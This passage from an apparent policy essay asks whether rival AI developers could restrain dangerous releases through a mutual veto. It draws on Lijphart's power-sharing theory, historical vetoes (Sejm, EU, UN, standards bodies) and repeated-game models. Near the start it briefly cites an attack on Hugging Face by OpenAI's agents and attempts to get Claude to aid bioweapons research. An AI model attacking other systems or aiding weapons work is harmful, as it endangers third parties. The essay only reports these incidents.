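Lijphart found that the segments in all seven of his main cases had faced a common outside danger at a crucial moment, such as an international crisis, an occupation or colonial rule. Hans Daalder noted in *State formation, parties and democracy* that practically all writers on the subject gave such threats as a major reason why leaders drew together.

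AI developers seem to have had a moment of this kind in September 2026, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI backed Amodei's call for a slower pace within a day. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, traced the alarm partly to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He also mentioned an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get its Claude models to do research that could help them build biological weapons.

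The danger here, though, comes from the developers' own products. Dutch Catholics and Protestants could both fear a foreign army without blaming each other for it. OpenAI and Anthropic can agree that advanced AI is dangerous while each believes that the other's next model is the bigger risk. Competition from China is a more familiar external threat, but it gives American developers a reason to release models sooner.

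Pappalardo warned that outside threats can divide as well as unite. Knappskog gives the example of Belgium, where the German invasions of both world wars may have brought some Belgians together but also worsened the language conflict, because French speakers thought the Flemish movement was too friendly with the occupiers.

Developers have even less shared loyalty. In a 1995 poll that Knappskog cites, 52% of Flemings and 65% of Walloons identified first with Belgium. AI researchers share a profession, and many share a concern about safety, but each company answers to its own owners. Amodei's plan for common limits among companies in democratic countries appeals to a shared political loyalty, but it leaves out the Chinese companies that build most of the best open models.

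The habit of compromise among AI developers is only months old. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) called it "a huge leap forward" for regulation that four leading laboratories had agreed on anything. Lijphart added traditions of accommodation to his list of conditions that favor power-sharing after Daalder argued that Lijphart had neglected them in the Netherlands and Switzerland, but he did not accept that power-sharing required them.

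### Leaders and followers

For Lijphart's system to work, leaders must strike bargains with rivals and then get their own supporters to accept the terms. Lijphart called this a difficult balancing act, because concessions that please other leaders tend to displease a leader's own supporters. It was easiest where followers were passive and deferential, as in the Netherlands before 1967. He attributed the weakening of power-sharing in India after the late 1960s largely to voters becoming more active and demanding.

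The head of an AI company has more direct control over a release than a party leader has over voters. When OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not have to persuade a congregation or a trade union. But the head of a company can still lose investors, employees and customers. Martin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. When he wrote, both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI shares had just fallen on news of a possible slowdown. Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which might spare him some of the pressure from investors for a while.

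Employees push AI developers both toward and away from restraint. Lijphart mostly worried about followers who resisted compromise, but some AI researchers want more restraint than their employers have shown. Martin mentions Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill all humans by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who echoed the warning.

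Other researchers want the public to use what they build. Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left Google in 2021 because it refused to release a chatbot he had helped develop, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). He then co-founded a rival, Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion to get him back and made him a leader of its Gemini project. In June 2026 he left again, for OpenAI.

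Google's decision not to release the chatbot prompted a leading researcher to leave and created a competitor. A release veto could have the same effects on a company whose leader had agreed to respect it.

### Why stable membership matters

Pappalardo rejected nearly all of Lijphart's conditions. In Knappskog's summary, he kept only two: stable segments, and leaders with a deferential, well-organised following. He described power-sharing as a pact among minorities that are neither willing nor able to change the existing distribution of power. A shrinking segment may stop cooperating because it fears losing its place.

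Frontier developers want to change the distribution of power, and releasing a better model is one of their main ways to do it. A new model can win over a rival's customers within weeks, whereas a Dutch housing law would have converted few Catholics to Protestantism. Members of a developers' body would therefore be voting on their rivals' attempts to overtake them.

Lijphart had four tests for whether a society is divided into segments. It must be possible to identify the segments exactly and to state their sizes, their boundaries must match those of political, social and economic organisations, and the segments' parties must keep roughly the same support from election to election. Companies are easy to identify, but their size depends on whether one counts users, revenue or capability. The boundaries between them are also blurred, since Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic while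 building models of their own.

Staff regularly move between AI developers. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported that Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures from Google in the same week. A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic. The Business Index, a business newsletter, reported in *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) that a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers go to Anthropic. These moves may help developers cooperate, since former colleagues find it easier to talk. They also make it harder for a leader to promise that a model the company withholds will not be built elsewhere by the same people.

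An AI developer's customers have less reason to be loyal than a religious party's voters. Some American companies already use Chinese open models, Olson reports, to save money and to protect themselves against frontier companies that might compete with them. On 1 December 2026 Amazon offered another alternative, a downloadable model called Ergo. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

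Lijphart's argument about retaliation holds only if the members will still be there later, with something to lose. Suppose that developer B blocks developer A's model in March, and A can retaliate only by blocking B's next model in September. By then another company may have bought B, or B may have fallen so far behind that its releases no longer matter. If B's leaders expect either outcome, the threat of retaliation will not restrain them in March.

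Mergers and new entrants also make it hard to decide who should hold a veto. If two members merge, the new company could keep one veto or two. If Amazon's next model reaches the frontier, the existing members must decide whether to give Amazon a veto over their releases, and they could keep it out by raising the entry standard. A divided country can use a census or an election result as some outside measure of which groups should count, while AI developers have benchmark rankings, which can change with every release.

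### Developers outside the body

A group's veto in a divided country blocks a law throughout that country, but a member's veto in a developers' body stops only one company's model, and developers outside the body can still release theirs.

The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from general benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models and about six months behind Amazon's Ergo. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

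Suppose a member blocks a rival's model in January for six months. If Chinese developers would have matched that model three months after its release, they could publish an equally capable one in April, halfway through the block. Epoch AI's estimate implies that an open model with comparable cyberattack capabilities would arrive in July or August, around the time the block ended. The veto would have given defenders some time to prepare, though less than six months in the first case, and the blocked model's developer would have lost its lead.

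This calculation may be too pessimistic. Raschka compared models that developers had already released, and developers who are behind can learn from the leaders' published models. Blocking a release might therefore slow outsiders too. But the members cannot block the releases of a company outside the body, so they cannot restrain it by retaliating.

It would also be hard to bring outsiders in. Olson notes that few people expect China to cooperate with a voluntary slowdown. The US government could restrict the use of Chinese models instead, but he thinks many American businesses might revolt.

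### The case for a small group of laboratories

The group of leading AI developers is fairly stable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all been in it since at least 2023, and the cost of training keeps most newcomers out. The companies persist even though researchers move between them. They also release models several times a year, so a developer that blocked a rival's release would soon give that rival a chance to retaliate. In that respect, retaliation might work better among developers than in a parliament, where a party may wait years for a chance to block a bill that its opponents badly want.

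Lijphart's historical cases give this argument some support. In his 1997 lecture, he argued that leaders in several countries turned to power-sharing without an earlier example to copy. His 1996 article on India shows that power-sharing can also grow gradually, without a founding pact, in a country with far more groups than he thought ideal. Three or four companies frightened by the same incidents might likewise work out a veto without first developing a culture of compromise.

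Three or four laboratories may be stable enough for retaliation to work over the next year or two, because each only has to expect that it will soon want to release another model. But Pappalardo's point about members who want to change their rank still applies. A developer that thinks it is about to take a decisive lead has less to fear from later vetoes, and one that is falling behind has more to gain from blocking the leader now. The leaders Lijphart described were also trying to prevent a civil war that would have hurt their own followers, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the companies.

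### Common decisions and a company's own affairs

The less obvious difference is in the veto's purpose, which Lijphart described in 1996 as letting minorities protect their autonomy. He found only one clear use of it in India, after the Supreme Court ruled in the 1985 Shah Bano case on a divorced Muslim woman's right to financial support from her former husband. The Muslim minority saw the ruling as an attack on its separate family law and persuaded the government and parliament to reverse it in 1986.

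In that case a group used its veto to keep common institutions out of what it regarded as its own affairs. A release veto would instead give rivals power over a decision that each company now makes for itself, as if Dutch Protestants could stop Catholics from opening a school.

A rule veto is closer to Lijphart's design. Suppose a standards body proposes to ban its members from publishing model weights. Developers that keep their weights private might always outvote an open-weight developer on this issue, which would make that developer something like a permanent minority. A veto would protect the open-weight developer's way of working, as Lijphart intended, but it could also block a rule that the other members considered essential for safety.

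Supporters of a release veto can reply that Lijphart limited autonomy to matters of a minority's "exclusive concern", and a dangerous release concerns other people too. A model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers affects people who have never dealt with its developer, whereas a Catholic school mainly affects Catholic families. The boundary was unclear even in Lijphart's examples. Critics of the 1986 Indian law objected that it harmed Muslim women, and the Supreme Court had argued for a single civil code for everyone.

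The reply is persuasive for releases that carry a serious risk to outsiders. It does not cover the ordinary commercial effects of a release, such as a lower price or a better coding tool, which may be what a rival fears most. A company that needs its customers to survive could sincerely see a competitor's harmless but excellent model as a threat to its vital interests.

If a dangerous release is everyone's business, a government or an independent body has at least as good a case for holding the veto as a rival developer does. The segments in Lijphart's theory together made up most of the population, so when all their leaders agreed on a common matter, they could claim to speak for nearly everyone it affected, which three or four AI companies cannot do.

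## How have vetoes worked among competing states and companies?

AI developers are rivals that cooperate only when it suits them. In that respect they are more like states in an international organisation, or companies on a standards committee, than like Dutch Catholics and Protestants. Vetoes in such groups have had very mixed results. In the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament, vetoes by single deputies eventually brought lawmaking almost to a halt. Most European governments have used their vetoes sparingly, while the permanent members of the UN Security Council have cast more than 300. Technical standards bodies, where competing companies do much of the work, generally avoid giving any company an absolute veto.

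### The liberum veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large eastern European state that disappeared in 1795, had a parliament of nobles called the Sejm. Its deputies represented regional assemblies and had to pass laws unanimously because all nobles counted as equals. From the mid-17th century, any deputy could use the liberum veto, or free veto, to end a session by calling out "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow!"). The laws of each session formed a single whole, so his objection also cancelled everything the deputies had already passed.

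The unanimity rule did much less damage at first. Other deputies often persuaded or frightened an objector into backing down, and if the objector held firm, only the law in question failed. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session continue past its time limit, which set a precedent. In 1669 another deputy broke up a session before it finished its work, and the session of 1688 ended before the deputies even elected a speaker.

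Of about 150 sessions of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures, about one in five of all sessions, to the liberum veto. Failures became more common late in the period. Only eight of the 18 sessions under Augustus II, who reigned from 1697 to 1733, passed any laws, and only one session did in the next thirty years.

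Russia and Prussia wanted Poland-Lithuania to stay weak, so they bribed deputies to break up sessions that might reform the state. Under majority rule they would have had to buy dozens of votes, but under the liberum veto, which let any deputy end a session, they needed only one. Fear of retaliation did little to restrain a bribed deputy, because once he had ended the session, his opponents had no proposals of his left to veto.

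Scholars disagree about how much harm the rule itself did. The political scientist Grzegorz Ekiert argues that it led to anarchy and left the country open to invasion. Dalibor Roháč, also a political scientist, credits it with restraining the monarchy and helping to preserve the rule of law and religious tolerance while much of Europe was at war over religion. Deputies could also avoid the veto by meeting as a "confederated" Sejm, which decided by majority. One such Sejm abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. In 1793 another, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, approved the loss of much of the country's territory. By then, majority rule evidently could not protect the country from its neighbours' armies, though earlier reforms might have made the country stronger.

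A developers' body would have a handful of members instead of well over a hundred, and each would have much more at stake than a single deputy did. Bribery would still be a risk, because an outsider who wanted to stop a release would have to win over only one member. The easiest target would probably be a company that had fallen behind and had no model of its own awaiting approval.

### The Luxembourg Compromise

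In 1965 the European Community had six members and was due to start deciding more questions by majority vote. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, wanted France to keep a veto over decisions that affected its interests. France boycotted the Council, where the member governments take decisions, for about seven months. It returned after the six governments met in Luxembourg in January 1966. They agreed that when a majority vote would affect a member's "very important interests", they would first try to find a solution everyone could accept. France thought they should keep talking until all six agreed, but the other five did not, and the text recorded the disagreement.

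The Luxembourg Compromise was an informal veto. Neither the European Commission nor the Court of Justice ever recognised it, according to Eurofound's *Luxembourg compromise*. Britain, which joined in 1973, invoked it only twice, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1986), the record of the British parliament. In July 1978 Britain objected to fishing agreements with Sweden and the Faroe Islands, and the ministers held no vote. Other governments also invoked the compromise, but there is no reliable count. A minister said in Hansard (1999) that neither the British government nor the Council's staff kept formal records.

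Counting formal objections would miss most of the Luxembourg Compromise's effect. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* describes how governments made unanimity the normal way of deciding and came to treat the compromise as a veto even on some minor issues. Ministers kept talking until all of them were satisfied, so the small number of formal objections did not mean that members used the veto with restraint. The same was true in Northern Ireland, where some decisions never reached the executive's agenda.

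Britain's second attempt to invoke the Luxembourg compromise failed. On 18 May 1982 it tried to postpone a vote on farm prices because it was unhappy with its contribution to the Community's budget. According to another answer in Hansard (1999), some governments argued that a member could invoke the compromise only over the subject under discussion. The Belgian chair went ahead with the vote. Douglas Hurd, a Foreign Office minister, protested that for 16 years the Community had settled matters of very important national interest by unanimity (Hansard, 1982). Deniau (1984) drew attention to the vote's importance.

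The compromise had worked because the other governments were willing to hold off voting, but in May 1982 enough of them refused to. It weakened further in 1987, when the Single European Act extended majority voting and a new Council rule let a simple majority of governments demand a vote. An informal promise among AI developers to respect one another's serious objections would probably be just as fragile, and would be most likely to fail when a member used an objection to bargain over another issue.

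### European Union unanimity today

The EU still needs unanimity for foreign policy, taxation and the admission of new members. Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, has collected reports of vetoes since mid-2011. His total had reached 48 by the end of March 2026, or a little more than three a year (Euronews, 2026). *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* (König and Junge, 2009) starts from the similar observation that governments with a veto usually support the changes the Commission proposes.

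Hungary cast 21 of the 48 vetoes and Poland seven, while most of the other governments cast two or fewer (Euronews, 2026). All these governments hold the same veto right, so the rule cannot explain why some used it more than others.

There is more disagreement than the veto count shows. Ovádek explains in *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes* that a government that opposes a measure can stay silent if it expects another to veto it. Some of Hungary's vetoes may therefore have suited governments that never had to defend them. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026) says the EU's diplomatic service proposes unambitious statements because it fears vetoes. It also warns that a foreign government can stop EU action by persuading one of 27 members. Russia and Prussia exploited much the same weakness in the Sejm.

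Governments also use vetoes to extract concessions on unrelated matters. According to another Euronews (2026) article, the EU has no formal way to tell such a veto from one that protects a real national interest, and abolishing the veto would require unanimity. In 1982 the other governments could refuse to accept Britain's objection because the treaty allowed them to vote, but governments cannot do that where the treaty requires unanimity.

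Other EU governments can put pressure on a member that uses its veto. FIIA, a Finnish foreign-policy institute, observes that Hungary repeatedly withdrew its vetoes when key governments pushed back forcefully. In December 2023, the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room instead of vetoing membership talks with Ukraine, and the other leaders agreed to open them. Hungary needed their cooperation on other matters, so this is some evidence for Lijphart's argument that members hold back from using a veto when they expect to need one another later.

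The EU has also changed what happens if governments fail to agree. Its freeze on certain assets used to need unanimous renewal every six months, so any single member could end it. In December 2025 the EU replaced the renewals with a long-term arrangement, and Hungary and its partners did not object. IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* suggested this might be the beginning of the end of unanimity in foreign policy. That looks premature, since by the end of March Hungary had vetoed €90 billion in aid for Ukraine.

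### The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has 15 members, but only the five permanent ones have a veto. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, let any member of its council block action, which led to gridlock. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the UN's founders gave the veto only to the major powers, partly to make sure they would join. Those powers would not accept a duty to act on decisions they had opposed. This reasoning resembles Lijphart's argument that a veto makes it safe for a minority to take part.

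By 7 April 2026 the five had cast 320 vetoes, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Adding the vetoes of September and October gives these totals, which leave out two that members cast in private:

| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990–October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
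| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 232 | 91 | 323 |

The permanent members' use of the veto in the UN Security Council has depended heavily on whether they could win votes. Before 1970, most UN members tended to side with the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States cast no vetoes. After decolonisation changed the UN's membership, the United States became the most frequent user of the veto. Britain and France have not cast one since December 1989.

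The best example of retaliation comes from December 1955, when 18 countries were applying to join the UN. The Soviet Union had agreed to a compromise on the understanding that the UN would admit all of them or none. The Republic of China, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union responded by vetoing all 13 non-communist applicants. The next day the UN admitted 16 of the 18. This is close to what Lijphart predicted, because retaliation came at once and a settlement soon followed. The settlement was possible because both sides had applicants they wanted to admit.

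Such exchanges are hard to find in recent decades. SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025) lists 16 disputes since 1990 in which the Council voted on competing drafts. Russia often vetoed a Western draft and offered its own, but the Russian drafts did not get the nine votes they needed, so the United States had no reason to veto them.

Only one of those disputes drew vetoes from opposing powers. On 18 October 2023 the United States vetoed a Brazilian draft on the war in Gaza, and a week later Russia and China vetoed an American one. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records that Russia had abstained on the Brazilian draft, so its own veto was probably not retaliation for the American one. In November the Council adopted a third text, from Malta, with no votes against.

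Retaliation is a weak threat at the UN partly because a major power can often act without the Council. NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorisation because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. Many vetoes also protect the member casting them or a close ally, as American vetoes protect Israel and Russian vetoes have protected Russia over Ukraine. A threat to block a later resolution is unlikely to outweigh that interest.

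The number of vetoes also depends on the tactics of those who propose resolutions. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Vetoes, insufficient votes and competing drafts reveal an increasingly divided Security Council*, count nine vetoes in the 1990s and 31 in the 2010s. They find that members increasingly call votes on drafts they know will fail, to display the disagreement publicly. The sponsors of the same-sex marriage motions at Stormont may have had a similar purpose.

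When two sides fail to agree, both can end up with an outcome neither proposed. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims, and a Russian draft then got only three votes. The American draft would have kept the UN peacekeeping mission there until April 2027, and the Russian draft until October 2027. Instead, the mission's mandate expired on 31 October, as reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026).

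Efforts to encourage restraint have had little visible effect. By March 2026, 130 countries had signed a code of conduct against blocking credible action on mass atrocities, according to Security Council Report. Britain and France were the only permanent members to sign, and neither had used its veto for decades. Since 2022 the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, has had to meet after most vetoes. Members that cast a veto do not have to explain it there, though through 2025 they all chose to speak. Vetoes still blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. In September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a panel of experts on Iran sanctions although 11 members had voted for it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The Assembly discussed the veto on 1 October but had no power to overturn it.

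Like the leading AI developers, the permanent members of the UN Security Council are few, powerful and able to act alone. But their vetoes usually block joint action, whereas a release veto would stop a rival from releasing its own model. Retaliatory vetoes might therefore hurt a developer more than they hurt Russia or the United States, provided the developer could not ignore them.

### Objections in standards bodies

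Technical standards bodies are the most similar of these cases to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Companies send engineers to agree on matters such as how devices connect or how to test a product's safety, and a standard can affect whose product sells. These bodies usually decide by consensus, but they define consensus so that one objector cannot block a standard indefinitely.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, but says it "need not imply unanimity". Its committees must try to reconcile conflicting arguments. At the main voting stage, two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must support a draft standard, and no more than a quarter of all votes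 cast may be against it. ISO doesn't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical reasons.

Suppose that 20 participating members vote, 14 for a draft and six against. The draft fails, because six is more than a quarter of 20. If two of the six gave no technical reasons, ISO would not count their votes. Only four of the remaining 18 votes would be against, and the draft would pass. Objectors can still delay a standard, but only if enough of them vote against it and give technical reasons.

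The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, relies on "rough consensus" rather than formal votes. The chair of a working group decides whether the group has properly considered an objection. In a 2014 guide to this practice, the engineer Pete Resnick explained that the group must address an objection but does not have to accommodate it. Five people can hold up a hundred if they raise a sound technical point that nobody has answered, but objectors without an argument may fail even if they outnumber supporters a hundred to five. Anyone who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal.

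These rules do not remove commercial motives. In a 2012 study, the economist Timothy Simcoe found that the IETF's production of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003, and he linked this to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became commercial. His study covers one organisation, but it suggests that consensus takes longer when participants have more money at stake.

A dispute over electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, shows how a company can use a standards body to delay a rival. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities write into law. In 1980 its members were to vote on allowing plastic conduit, which Indian Head made and an expert panel had approved. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American producer of steel conduit, worked with other steel interests to recruit 230 new members to vote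 against it. They spent more than $100,000 on memberships and travel, and group leaders used walkie-talkies to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. The code allowed plastic conduit in low buildings in its 1984 edition and in all buildings in 1987, so the steel producers had delayed it by several years. Indian Head sued under competition law and won, and the US Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. The jury had found that Allied Tube subverted the process, even though it acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. An AI developer that objected to a rival's model might have equally mixed motives, and with a veto it could block the release without recruiting 230 people.

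### What carries over to AI developers

A small membership leaves fewer possible blockers and makes it harder for outsiders who want a decision stopped to find a member willing to block it. The UN's founders therefore had good reason not to repeat the League of Nations' unanimity rule. But Hungary alone accounts for almost half of the EU's recorded vetoes, so a body of four developers could still be held up by its least cooperative member. A small membership helps less if one member expects to gain by blocking the rest.

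What a member loses by blocking is probably more important. Hungary sometimes gave way because it wanted other things from the same governments, while a Polish deputy could take a bribe to block and then go home. Developers deal with one another on fewer subjects than EU governments do, and delaying a competitor can be profitable, as it was for the steel companies.

Ways around a veto limit the damage from a deadlock, but they also weaken the veto. Polish deputies could form a confederated Sejm, which decided by majority vote, and NATO could act without the Security Council's approval. A developer could likewise leave the body and release its model despite an objection, even if the model was dangerous.

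Requiring reasons seems to help only when someone other than the objector can judge them and overrule the objection. ISO can disregard an unexplained vote, and in 1982 the other European governments could reject Britain's argument. At the UN, members explain their vetoes in the General Assembly, but the vetoes stand. Whoever judges the reasons also has to decide quickly. Until the early 1990s, IBM let any department head block a company-wide strategy by declaring a "non-concur", and senior managers often took months to settle the dispute. Louis Gerstner abolished the practice after he became chief executive. A delay of that length could erase the lead of an AI developer that is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

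## Would rival developers refrain from blocking each other?

Two developers that release models equally often could restrain each other by threatening to answer one block with another. The threat works if a release benefits its maker more than it harms the rival, and if both companies care enough about their later releases. It does not restrain a company that has fallen well behind. Lijphart stated his argument about retaliation informally, and a simple repeated game shows when it holds.

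### A repeated game

Suppose developers A and B can each veto the other's releases. The game has these assumptions:

- In every period, A and B each have one new model ready.
- A release earns its maker v and costs the rival l, mostly in lost customers.
- Blocking is free, and a blocked model never earns anything.
- Both decide at the same time, so the reply to a block comes one period later.
- Each sees what the other blocks, and both know v and l.
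- If one developer blocks, the other blocks all its releases for ever after. The first then has nothing left to protect, so it keeps blocking too.
- Each cares only about its own money, and gives next period's money a weight of d, between 0 and 1, compared with this period's.
- Neither of them expects a particular period to be the last.

If nobody blocks, each developer earns v − l in every period. With v = 10 and l = 6, for example, each earns 4 per period, which is worth 4/(1 − d) today if it continues forever. If B blocks A's model, B avoids the loss of 6 and earns the full 10 this period, but earns nothing in any later period. B therefore holds back if 4/(1 − d) is at least 10, which requires d to be at least 0.6. In general, B holds back if d ≥ l/v.

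The weight d reflects B's impatience and also the chance that one of the companies will merge, fail or drop out of the race before the next period. If B would otherwise give next period's money a weight of 0.9 but sees only a 60% chance that the contest will continue, d is 0.54 and B blocks.

The time between releases also matters. Suppose a developer values money a year from now half as much as money today. With one release a year, d is 0.5, which is too low for the threat to work, but with one every three months it is about 0.84, which is high enough. Frontier developers release models several times a year, which favours restraint.

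A high d makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to block everything, neither gains by holding back, so mutual blocking can also last indefinitely. The outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other at the start.

### A rival that releases more often

Now suppose that A releases models at rate a and B at rate b. If B blocks, it avoids a loss of al in that period, but from the next period it gives up the bv that its own releases would have earned. The condition for B to hold back becomes d ≥ al/(bv). With the same v and l as before, it works out as follows:

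| A's releases for each release by B | Lowest d at which B holds back |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2, which is impossible |

When A releases twice as often as B, B loses 12 to A's models for every 10 it earns from its own. B would rather have no releases at all, so the threat of losing its own does not deter it from blocking A's. A needs a d of only 0.3 to refrain from blocking B's. With these values, the threat stops deterring B once A releases more than about 1.7 times as often. Retaliation is therefore best at restraining the company that releases more often, which has less reason to block.

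A company can also fall behind on quality. If A's models are better, B may lose more than 6 from each A release and gain less than 10 from each of its own, which raises the threshold in the same way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a related result in a model of states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Both sides find a pause rational when their capabilities are nearly equal, and the outcome depends on the size of the gap between them.

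Some experimental evidence fits the game's prediction that the laggard is harder to restrain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a development race in pairs. In each round a player chose a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe one, worth one and a half steps and more money. Unsafe moves raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. However, the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The players also had no veto.

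More members make restraint harder still. Suppose B has three rivals, and each rival's release lowers B's payoff by 3. B avoids a loss of 9 by blocking all three, while retaliation can still take away only the 10 B earns from its own release, so the threshold rises to 0.9. Each blocked rival could at least retaliate without help, because one veto stops a release.

### When both prefer to block everything

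If a release costs the rival more than it earns its maker (l > v), the threat of retaliation no longer deters blocking. Suppose a release earns its maker 6 and costs the rival 10. With equal release rates, each developer loses 4 in a period when both release and nothing when both block. Both are better off blocking everything, so neither fears that the other will block in return.

A price war could produce such numbers. If A launches a cheaper model, it may win a few of B's customers at a low price, while B has to cut its price for everyone who stays. The customers gain most of what B loses, but they have no veto. Two companies that blocked each other's cheap models might look very careful about safety to outsiders, although competition law could treat an agreement to do so as an offence.

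### Restraint without a veto

Developers might also slow down without a veto, despite the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described in July 2026 (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have worked out when companies that care only about profit would slow down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both companies' profits.

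If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing regardless of the risk is not stable. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. The boundaries between these levels depend on how much a company's own progress raises its profit (α), how much its rival's progress lowers it (β), and the speed of safety research as a share of full speed (g). When the risk is constant, the lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper boundary is (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown if disasters arrive at a rate below 0.5 per unit of time, and racing regardless of the risk is not an equilibrium above a rate of 1.

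In the intermediate range, the companies can support a slowdown with a threat much like the one in the veto game: if either speeds up, both race for ever. The threat works exactly when each company would do better from the slowdown than from a race. But carrying it out would endanger everyone else. One advantage of a veto is that the companies could punish cheating by blocking releases instead.

However, a release veto would not stop a company from developing models in secret. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. If safety research moves at half of full speed and rivals see new capabilities six months late, a cheating company gains a lead of three months' full-speed development before anyone can respond. Rivals would find out sooner if outside evaluators reported on companies'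 internal progress.

### Delays, motives and mistakes

The veto game assumes that a block destroys a release, but a block is more likely to delay it. If a delay deprives the maker of half of v and spares the rival half of l, the threshold stays at 0.6, because the gain from blocking and the loss from retaliation shrink equally. Often, though, the gain would shrink less than the loss. B might use the delay to release its own model first and so avoid 80% of l. If A's later retaliation deprives B of only half of v, the threshold rises to 0.96.

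Retaliation is also weaker because a developer that can't sell its model can still use it for research and coding. If internal use preserves 30% of what the release would have earned, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.86.

A harder problem is that A cannot easily tell whether B blocked its model out of fear or to protect B's own sales. If A retaliates against every block, it also deters honest safety objections. With d at 0.8, B's future earnings from continued releases are worth 16, so B will block A's model only if the release would cost B more than that. A model that helped criminals attack hospitals might cost B almost nothing, so B might not block it. Developers would then use the veto as rarely as Lijphart hoped, but it would do little for safety.

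A could instead agree not to retaliate against safety objections, but then B would call every objection a safety objection. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes that groups should have to justify their vetoes with public reasons. For AI models, that would again require an independent judge, and one with enough technical knowledge to assess those reasons. Haymond cites critics who say that a member that never accepted the arrangement might use its veto to wreck it. A developer that joined only under government pressure might do that, and the threat of deadlock would not deter it.

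Permanent retaliation also does great harm if it starts by mistake. If there is a 5% chance in each period that A misreads an honest objection as an attack, the chance that all releases have stopped for good is more than half after 14 periods. That is three and a half years if there is a release every three months.

A milder reply can work equally well. If A blocks one of B's models for each one that B blocked, B gains 6 now and loses 10 next period. B holds back if 10d is at least 6, so the threshold for d is again 0.6. A mistake also means losing one release instead of all of them. But B has to accept A's block without retaliating. If B thinks A started the quarrel, each block can lead to another, as in the exchange of vetoes over UN membership in 1955.

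In the race experiment, according to Fernández Domingos and Han, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds that a player would make an unsafe move in the next round by roughly 80% in the fullest version of the analysis. This supports Lijphart's expectation that people respond in kind. The experiment gives less support to the idea that fear of such a response deters people from acting first, since players often chose the unsafe move in all three versions of the race.

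### A lead that changes hands, or ends the race

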